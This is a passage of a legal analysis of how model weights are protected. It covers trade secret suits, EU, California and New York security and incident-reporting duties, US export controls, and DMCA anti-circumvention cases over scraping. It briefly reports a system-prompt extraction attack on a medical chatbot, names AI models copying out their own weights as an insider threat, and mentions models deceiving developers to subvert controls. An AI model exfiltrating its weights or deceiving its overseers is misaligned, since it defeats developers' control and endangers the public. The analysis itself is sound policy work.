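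*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* raised the question of improper means in a simpler setting. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its Canadian rival in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway used a medical professional's credentials to gain access and then entered instructions designed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden text that guides a model's behaviour. A system prompt is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than ordinary answers, because the company never meant customers to see it. But if anyone can get the chatbot to reveal the prompt by wording a request the right way, a defendant can argue that the owner did not take reasonable measures to protect it. No ruling in the case appears to have settled whether such questioning is improper.

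For now, the false accounts are probably the strongest part of a claim like Anthropic's, and its main weakness is the lack of an obvious secret. Breach of contract is easier to establish if the terms of service forbid distillation. The model's owner still has to prove who was behind the accounts, show what the breach cost it, and collect the money, possibly from a company in China.

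## Laws that require developers to guard weights

Contract, copyright and trade secret law give a model's owner claims that it can pursue or drop. That works well enough when the owner bears the loss. But if a criminal group steals a model that is good at hacking and uses it to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who have no trade secret claim against the thief. The developer may even prefer to keep the theft quiet. A company that weighs only its own losses will probably spend less on security than the people at risk would want.

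Lawmakers have begun to require developers to protect themselves, whether or not they would choose to. In an act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The EU and New York have passed laws with similar aims. The US federal government has tried export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology.

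### The EU's duty of "adequate" protection

The EU AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk because they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article does not define "adequate".

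A Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard. The European Commission (2026) reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part about security.

Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code defines the outsiders as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They are similar to the criminal syndicates that RAND's SL3 should stop. Insiders include disgruntled employees,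 senior managers and planted spies, as well as AI models that might copy out their own weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a provider with a similar standard would have to explain that gap.

The minimum list does not mention states. A leading developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect attacks from them, but if it names them in its goal, it has to describe how it will stop them, although according to Anthropic no leading developer can currently do so.

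The Code then lists measures much like RAND's, such as a register of every device that stores weights, encryption, and limits on output. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

The security commitment has one large exemption, for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense from the public's point of view, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But every strong open-weight release exempts more closed models, and Kimi K3 may already exempt all but the best. The commitment also doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. Comparing average scores could exempt a model with one unusually dangerous ability.

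### What the EU regulator gets to see

Before a model goes on the market, the signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how they meet the goal. It should also cover how far the measures follow guidance such as RAND's, and include any available reports from outside security reviewers. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally update the report at least every six months.

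The AI Office receives this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office can therefore read details that Anthropic withholds from the public versions of its risk reports.

Most of the evidence still comes from the company itself. The Code calls for independent security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company makes that judgement first. The security commitment covers training as well as release, but the full report isn't due until the model reaches the market. By then, the company may have been storing valuable checkpoints for months.

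The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Until then, the AI Office could only talk to providers informally. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

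The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August and reports that in some of them the Office asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. The documents providers submit are probably more useful than such an evaluation for assessing weight security, because testing how a model behaves reveals little about who can copy it.

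### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must describe, among other things, the "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer or modification by outsiders or insiders.

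The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but the company must do what its framework describes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the company changes the framework substantially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

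New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring it into line with California's law, so large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write further rules and enforce them. The department could use that power to specify what a description of weight security has to contain. The final act leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

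SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, whereas the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general may well worry such a company more than the penalty.

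### Which thefts a developer has to report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

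*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same words. New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Suppose a company discovers on 10 March 2027 that an engineer has copied its model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, so the company doesn't have to report the theft to New York or California. In June, someone who bought the copy uses it to sabotage a water plant and injures several people. If the company learns on 10 June that its model was involved, it must report to New York by 13 June and to California by 25 June, although it could have warned both states three months earlier. The company may also never learn that its model was involved.

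The EU's Code is stricter. A signatory has five days to send the AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and the Code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights. The company in the example would have to report by 15 March. However, the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and its definitions take priority over the Code's. A provider could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it causes such harm.

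The July intrusion into Hugging Face exposed similar gaps, although nobody stole weights. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under the state laws. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in those laws require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident arguably met some of these conditions, but it is far from clear that it met them all.

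Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. They argue mainly that governments need reports to find out how dangerous an incident was, so the duty to report should not depend on already knowing that. This seems right, especially for weights, because a warning would help most between the theft and the first harmful use of the stolen model. It could, for example, give hospitals and software companies time to prepare for attacks by a model with known abilities.

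### Export control of weights, and then of access

Export controls prohibit a company from sending a file to certain people or places without a government licence, but they don't normally specify how the company must guard the file.

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, the US Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the first export controls on model weights, along with new controls on chips (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, or to move them between or within foreign countries. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training. The rule did not cover published weights,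 and it made exceptions for some recipients. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to meet some of the more demanding conditions. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the licensing requirement for weights never took practical effect.

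On 12 June 2026, the same department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented because it extended export controls to providing access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's description.

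Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers that day, although the order concerned only foreign nationals. It presumably had no quick way to identify those customers, since accounts normally record a payment card and a network address but not nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

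The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them.

### A weights file and remote use

The January 2025 rule would not have required a licence for a customer in Toronto to send Claude a question, because she would not have received any weights, but under the June 2026 order Anthropic needed a licence to let her use the two models. Both would have covered copying the weights to a data centre in Toronto, even if it served only Americans.

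There is good reason to license transfers of weights more strictly than remote use, because a provider can end remote access in minutes, as Anthropic showed, but no government can recall a file once it has gone abroad. Controlling remote access does not stop a thief who already has a copy, however, and controlling the file does not stop a remote customer from misusing or distilling the model.

Export licensing also fails to stop hackers, because they don't apply for licences. The January rule addressed theft most directly through its storage conditions, which disappeared with the rest of the rule. The June order provided roughly similar protection against insiders by barring foreign employees from accessing the models without a licence. However, nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal, and an American engineer with debts or a grievance could still have copied the weights.

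| Regime | Trigger | Duty | Proof | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic-risk model, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Adequate cybersecurity; under the Code, report exfiltration within 5 days | Model Report to the AI Office, normally unredacted | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ calculations; revenue above $500 million for the framework | Publish and follow weight-security practices; report thefts that cause injury within 15 days | Published framework, with redactions | Up to $1 million |
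| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, but report within 72 hours | Published framework, plus whatever the regulator's rules require | Civil fines, lower than in the original bill |
| US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Transfer of closed weights from a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Obtain a licence or qualify for an exception; meet storage conditions | Licence, or evidence that an exception applies | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
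| US order of June 2026 (lifted) | Transfer of Mythos or Fable models, or access by foreign nationals | Obtain a licence | Licence | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |

### Are the duties too vague?

When Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A similar criticism could apply to the EU's "adequate level" of protection and the Code's requirement for confidential computing "as appropriate". Companies can't be sure they have complied with such rules, and regulators may struggle to prove violations.

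A sample *Safety and Security Framework* on METR's website, apparently written with a draft of the Code in mind, commits the developer to at least RAND's SL3. The final Code is less strict and mentions RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

Defenders of flexible wording usually argue that lists of controls go out of date and don't suit every company. Anthropic found this with its own early policy. The Code avoids some of the vagueness by specifying the attacker instead of the defence. A company can hire ten professionals, give them a few months and €1 million, and see whether they get the weights, which is a much clearer test than asking whether its security is "adequate".

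This defence works less well for California's law, which doesn't specify which attackers developers must guard against or how, and instead holds each company to its own published framework. A developer that promises two-party approval for every read of the weights breaks its framework the first time an administrator skips the step, while one that promises "strong access controls" will rarely break its own. The law may therefore encourage companies to promise less, although customers and journalists can at least compare what they publish.

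### Are they too costly?

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter shared some of the concern about cost. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. In their statement on the final version, they warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria. Otherwise, companies well behind the leaders would have to meet duties intended for the most advanced models. California and New York partly avoid this problem by using a higher threshold and a revenue test.

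For the companies that remain, the duties add less than the full cost of the security measures, because a developer already has to protect its weights against rivals and take reasonable measures to keep its trade secret claims. The duties add cost mainly where the public has more to lose from a theft than the company does, which is why they exist.

Reporting is comparatively easy. California requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a brief notice could come first and the full account later, so that staff can deal with the attack before writing about it. Different deadlines in each state are inconvenient, but a company can work to the shortest. California's law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal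 reporting rule, if one is adopted.

A more serious problem is that a detailed description of a company's defences would be very useful to a thief. California allows redactions for this reason and exempts incident reports from its public records law. The AI Office collects unredacted reports from several leading developers, which makes it an attractive target too. It has to keep these reports confidential and needs staff who can judge them. The Code's drafters backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and wanted much faster hiring of technical specialists. With too few specialists, the AI Office could have a complete list of a developer's controls but be unable to tell whether they work.

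## Anti-circumvention law and the collection of training data

AI developers restrict access to their own model weights, but they also use programs to collect text, images and music from websites whose owners want to keep those programs out. In the United States, these owners increasingly rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the anti-circumvention rule that Congress passed in 1998 to stop the piracy of DVDs and software. By May 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty lawsuits accusing companies of violating section 1201 by using automated tools to download YouTube videos and other web data, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026).

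### Why website owners turned to section 1201

LinkedIn tried to use computer-misuse law to stop hiQ Labs from scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022. The court doubted that opening a page that needs no password could count as access "without authorization". It also feared that platforms would create "information monopolies" if they could decide who may collect public data. hiQ eventually gave up and went out of business, but companies that collect web data took the ruling to mean that scraping public pages was legal, as McCarthy explains in *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention*.

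Contract claims are also limited, because a website's terms bind only those who accept them. Meta lost a contract claim against the data company Bright Data, which had scraped its pages while logged out. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* lists that loss among the reasons for the move to section 1201. But contract claims can still work. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* reports that Judge Trina Thompson refused in September 2026 to keep the claims there. It says she also found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic, citing 100,000 alleged visits by the company's bots.

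A defendant in an ordinary copyright case can argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission, for example for criticism or research. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* notes that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* called AI training highly transformative, which counts in favour of fair use. A website owner who sues under section 1201 may be able to avoid that defence. McCarthy adds that the owner may not need to register the copyright first, and can also sue the companies that make the scraping tools.

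### What section 1201 forbids

The statute distinguishes access controls, which restrict who can open a work, from copy controls, which limit what people can copy once they have opened it.

| | Bypassing the measure | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(1) | Forbidden by section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201 | Forbidden by section 1201(b)(1) |

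Congress deliberately did not ban bypassing copy controls. Copying can be fair use, so a ban would have punished people who were entitled to copy, according to a brief by the AI music companies Suno and Udio that Authors Alliance quotes. Someone accused of bypassing a measure therefore has good reason to argue that it controls only copying, not access.

The bans on tools cover making, importing, offering and providing them. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for circumvention. Any one of these is enough, so a tool with legitimate uses can still be illegal.

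A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. For an encrypted e-book, the information is the password, the process is decryption, and the authority comes from the publisher. Circumventing such a measure means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's permission. *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) sets out these provisions in the case against Udio.

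A court can order a violator to stop and can award the plaintiff's losses, the violator's profits and legal costs. A plaintiff who can't prove a loss can instead ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Wilful violation for financial gain is also a crime.

These amounts make sense for someone who sells a few hundred devices, but scrapers operate on a much larger scale. SerpApi, a Texas company that Google and Reddit have both sued, calculated that Google's claim would come to $7.06 trillion at the minimum rate (SerpApi, 2026), which corresponds to about 35 billion acts. The company's reported annual revenue is a few million dollars. A judge is unlikely to award such a sum, but even a tiny fraction of it could ruin a small defendant, which gives plaintiffs a strong position in settlement talks.

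### Fair use and the link to infringement

Suppose a critic decrypts a film to show ten seconds of it in a review. Showing the extract may well be fair use, but decrypting the film is a separate act, and courts disagree about whether it violates section 1201 when nobody infringes the copyright.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold a compatible remote control. The remote bypassed a security feature in the opener's software, but customers who had bought the opener were entitled to use that software. The Federal Circuit, which hears mainly patent appeals, rejected the claim because the circumvention had no reasonable connection to copyright infringement. Under this reasoning, the critic would probably not be liable.

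The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played the early levels of World of Warcraft for its users. The court held that Congress had created a new right against circumvention, separate from a copyright owner's traditional rights, that applies even when no infringement follows. Under this reading, the critic would be liable unless an exemption applied.

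*MDY* fits the wording of section 1201(a) better, because the section doesn't mention infringement. But under that reading, as *Chamberlain* shows, a manufacturer could put a little protected code in a product and then use copyright law to stop competitors from making compatible parts. The disagreement matters a great deal to AI developers because a court that follows *MDY* could find that training a model on some videos was fair use and still hold the developer liable for how it got them. *MDY* is binding on federal judges in California, where many of the largest developers are based.

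### Google and Reddit against SerpApi

SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results to other companies. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small program, called a challenge, to browsers it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the expected information without the user noticing, but most bots fail. SearchGuard also uses CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to Google, SerpApi soon got past SearchGuard by disguising its searches as those of human users, and by solving a challenge once and passing the result to many other browsers.

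In October 2025, Reddit, a discussion site whose posts are popular training data, sued SerpApi and two other data-collection companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York. It also sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service and is a customer of SerpApi. Google displays extracts from Reddit in its search results under a licence from Reddit. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three data-collection companies couldn't get past Reddit's own defences and so took its content from Google, opening almost three billion results pages with Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. Google then sued SerpApi in California in December 2025.

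#### Google's two dismissals

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims on 20 July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Google had described its results as compilations of public information that often come with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that may contain licensed images. By that description, some pages have no copyrighted content. The judge held that SearchGuard doesn't control access to a copyrighted work on those pages, and she permanently dismissed the claims about them.

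Google could renew its claim for pages with copyrighted images, but it also had to address the requirement that an access control operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google had not described the terms of its image licences, and a licence to display a photograph doesn't necessarily include permission to restrict access to it.

On 10 August Google filed a new complaint with some of the missing terms. Search Engine Journal's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* reports that one partner's contract requires commercially reasonable efforts to protect its content from outside access. Google also cited a second content provider, as well as its licence from Reddit and its privacy policy, which promises to guard photos and reviews that users upload. On 9 November the judge found all four insufficient, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against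 SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She also found too little in the complaint to infer that the content was creative enough for copyright, according to Weld's *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* (2026).

SerpApi lost many of its other arguments. The judge accepted that disguising bots as people and sharing solved challenges would count as circumvention, and that a plaintiff does not have to own the copyright. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful, and she gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

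To win with this strategy, Google has to emphasise how much of other people's copyrighted work appears on its pages, which could count against it when those people sue. Meredith Rose of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said the company had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

#### Why Reddit got further

On 31 July, eleven days after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's main claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, he reasoned that Reddit's posts are mostly original writing and that at least some extracts in Google's results were plausibly long enough for copyright protection. The rule that excludes short phrases applies to names and slogans of a few words, not passages of several sentences.

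Engelmayer also held that SearchGuard controls access even though people can read the pages it protects. He compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. McCarthy rejects this kind of argument. He compares SearchGuard to a traffic cop because it regulates how fast and with what software people reach a page, not whether they may read it. If such limits count as access controls, any website could use copyright law to enforce its preferences.

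Engelmayer has the better argument on the wording of the statute, because an unrecognised browser has to complete a process before Google sends the page, and the definition requires little more. McCarthy has a point about what Congress intended, since Google built SearchGuard to stop bots from using its servers and would presumably want it even if every result were in the public domain.

The two judges disagreed about permission on similar evidence. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit had authorised Google to use SearchGuard, because Reddit's user agreement gives it rights in the posts, and its contract with Google restricts their use and requires protection against unauthorised access. He held that an owner can authorise protective measures in general without approving a particular system. In November, Gonzalez Rogers held that the Reddit licence, as Google described it, did not show that the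 owners had authorised SearchGuard. The rulings may differ partly because of who was suing. Reddit could confirm that it had given permission, including for posts its own staff had written, whereas Google had to prove that someone else had given it. But the judges also seem to disagree about how specific the permission has to be. A website that wants to rely on section 1201 would be wise to write the permission into its contracts.

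Engelmayer treated Perplexity as a possible violator in its own right, because it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran the queries itself. An AI developer therefore can't assume that only its supplier is liable. Buying a finished dataset is different, since the buyer may have had no part in bypassing access controls.

The judge dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard doesn't restrict what people do with a page once they have it. He also dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims, which he thought federal copyright law overrides, but let a civil conspiracy claim proceed. In December the court largely refused to release Oxylabs from the case, and found that neither its legitimate uses nor its location in Lithuania was a reason to excuse it (Koenig, 2026).

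### Who has suffered an injury

SerpApi argues that Reddit is the wrong plaintiff because Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, and because Google, not Reddit, runs SearchGuard. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, said in a press release that no court had allowed a DMCA claim by a company in that position (SerpApi, 2026). But the statute lets "any person injured by a violation" sue, and both judges held that this includes more than copyright owners. Engelmayer wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026).

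A further objection is that plaintiffs may lack standing to sue in US federal court. The Constitution requires them to show, among other things, a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation is not enough by itself. Lost money counts, but an intangible harm has to resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold, 2026) uses *MDY* against the plaintiffs who rely on it. It argues that if bypassing a lock is unlawful even when nobody infringes copyright, and if copyright owners historically had no right to prevent mere access, then a plaintiff who complains only about access may have no recognised injury.

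Their closest precedent is *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a judge dismissed a claim under section 1202, a neighbouring provision on the removal of copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived claims by two media companies against OpenAI over the removal of such information. This appears to be the same case, so the argument has probably lost its best support.

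It also failed against Reddit. Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence because SerpApi's tool already gave it the posts. Google and OpenAI do pay Reddit, with Google reportedly paying about $60 million a year. He also gave weight to Reddit's reputation. Users discuss illness, addiction and other sensitive subjects partly because they can delete what they wrote, but a scraper keeps its copy after they delete the original.

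The objection remains useful against weaker plaintiffs. A small site that sells no licences and can show only that a bot opened some of its pages would have trouble describing a loss.

### From a request to a lock

Courts have considered many kinds of measures under section 1201, and most of the recent rulings concern only the pleadings. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The defendant can still win after the evidence is presented.

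| Measure | Case | Ruling | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025) | Not an access control | Pleadings |
| YouTube's lack of a download button and its changing web addresses | *Yout v. RIAA* (2022) | Access control | Pleadings, appealed |
| YouTube's rolling cipher | *Cordova v. Huneault* and *Sony v. Udio* (2026) | Plausibly an access control | Pleadings |
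| SearchGuard | *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) | Access control | Pleadings |
| CAPTCHA on a ticket website | *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) | Access control | Preliminary injunction |
| Encryption on DVDs | *Universal v. Corley* (2001) | Access control | Injunction after trial, upheld on appeal |

#### robots.txt

A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that bots should not visit. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, alleged that OpenAI had ignored these instructions on its sites. Judge Sidney Stein compared them to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A bot can open the page without a key or password, just as a visitor can walk past the sign, so the file was not an access control and there was nothing to circumvent.

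Ziff Davis then made a stronger version of the argument. It alleged that reputable bots obey robots.txt automatically, that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use it, and that OpenAI had later reprogrammed its own bot to ignore it. Stein rejected this three days after the first ruling. Barry Sookman quotes him as saying that the file has an effect only if the bot's creator first chooses to obey it. OpenAI's alleged behaviour may look bad, especially after its advice to website owners, but the ruling seems right about the statute, because section 1201 protects technological controls and a breach of trust needs some other remedy.

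#### The rolling cipher

YouTube's measure is harder to classify. To play a video, a browser has to request the file from a web address that contains a valid signature. YouTube sends the signature in scrambled form, along with code that unscrambles it, and changes the scrambling method from time to time. In a simplified example, the page might contain "4KX9", which the code reverses, and the server sends the video only if the request contains "9XK4". A later version of the code might swap the first two characters instead. Every ordinary browser does this calculation when it plays a video, and a downloading tool does it too but then saves the file.

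In *Cordova*, one YouTube creator accused others of copying his videos. According to Slashdot, the defendants said they might have used screen recording, which wouldn't involve the cipher. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the claim proceed in January 2026. She thought it was enough that YouTube restricts downloading, even though anyone can watch the videos. In *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, McCarthy (2026) objects that almost every modern website uses changing addresses, tokens and rate limits, so this reasoning could make ordinary data collection count as circumvention. He also criticises the ruling for not discussing *Chamberlain* or any other way to limit the statute.

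Three months later Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled more cautiously in a case against Udio. Sony and other record companies allege that Udio downloaded their recordings from YouTube with a tool called yt-dlp and trained its music generator on them. Udio replied that the cipher is only a copy control, since anyone can listen to the recordings. The companies compared it to DVD encryption, which courts treat as an access control even though people who buy a DVD may watch it. Hellerstein wrote that he couldn't settle the question without knowing more about how the cipher works, and invited Udio to raise it again. In May he applied the same reasoning to independent musicians' claims about Spotify and YouTube, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

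The DVD comparison is weakened by one difference: a DVD player needs a licensed key, whereas YouTube sends the unscrambling code to every visitor. But the statute doesn't require a measure to be secret or strong, and a visitor who doesn't run the code can't get the video. The outcome may depend on whether judges regard the stream and the saved file as the same. If they do, the cipher only limits copying, but if they regard the file as separate and never offered to the public by YouTube, the cipher controls access to it.

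The Second Circuit could answer this in *Yout*, a case about a website for saving audio from YouTube. The district court ruled against Yout partly because its software changes a value in the address to reach a downloadable file. In *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, Van der Sar (2025) reports the Recording Industry Association of America's argument that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with a right to download a copy. GitHub and others reply that the ruling could also threaten ad blockers, screen readers and web archives. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled in April, and a decision would bind the New York judges in the Udio and Reddit cases.

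#### Open doors and better bots

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a lock on one door of a house doesn't control access if another door is open. The Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in *MDY v. Blizzard*. Blizzard's anti-cheat system controlled access to the parts of the game on its own servers, but it didn't count as an access control for the parts that players could reach on their own computers without passing the check. An anti-bot system on a website's pages could likewise fail to count as an access control for articles that the site also offers in an open feed.

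In *Ticketmaster*, the judge treated a CAPTCHA as an effective control because bots couldn't solve it. Better AI now lets many bots solve CAPTCHAs, so defendants may argue that a CAPTCHA is no longer an effective control. This argument seems weak, because the definition depends on what a measure requires in its ordinary operation, not on whether a skilled intruder can defeat it. Section 1201 would protect little if it stopped covering a measure once someone had learned to defeat it.

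### Encrypted weights

Encryption of model weights is clearly an access control, since section 1201 lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention. Permission for the encryption is also easy to prove, because the developer normally encrypts the file itself or tells a cloud company to do so. But section 1201 protects access to copyrighted works, and copyright probably doesn't cover weights.

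Suppose an administrator at the hospital that runs a developer's model on its own servers forges an attestation, uses it to obtain the key from the key broker, and decrypts the weights. If the weights are not a copyrighted work, the developer's claim fails for the same reason as Google's claim about pages with no copyrighted content. *MDY* doesn't help the developer, because even there the court required the access control to protect a copyrighted work.

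#### Code behind the same lock

The developer could reply that the same encryption also protects copyrighted material. An encrypted package may contain the program that runs the model, instructions for staff, and a long, human-written system prompt. Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning gives this argument some support, because she held that SearchGuard need not be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material and let Google bring its claim again for pages that contained some. Under *MDY*, it also wouldn't matter that the thief wanted only the weights.

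How well anti-circumvention law protects encrypted weights depends on what else the key decrypts. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the key decrypts the weights, while the serving software can be a separate program. If the encrypted file contains only weights and labels such as "layer 12", the labels are probably too short for copyright. If the program is open-source software that anyone can download, encrypting another copy doesn't control access to it. The developer therefore needs to encrypt original, unpublished material under the same key as the weights.

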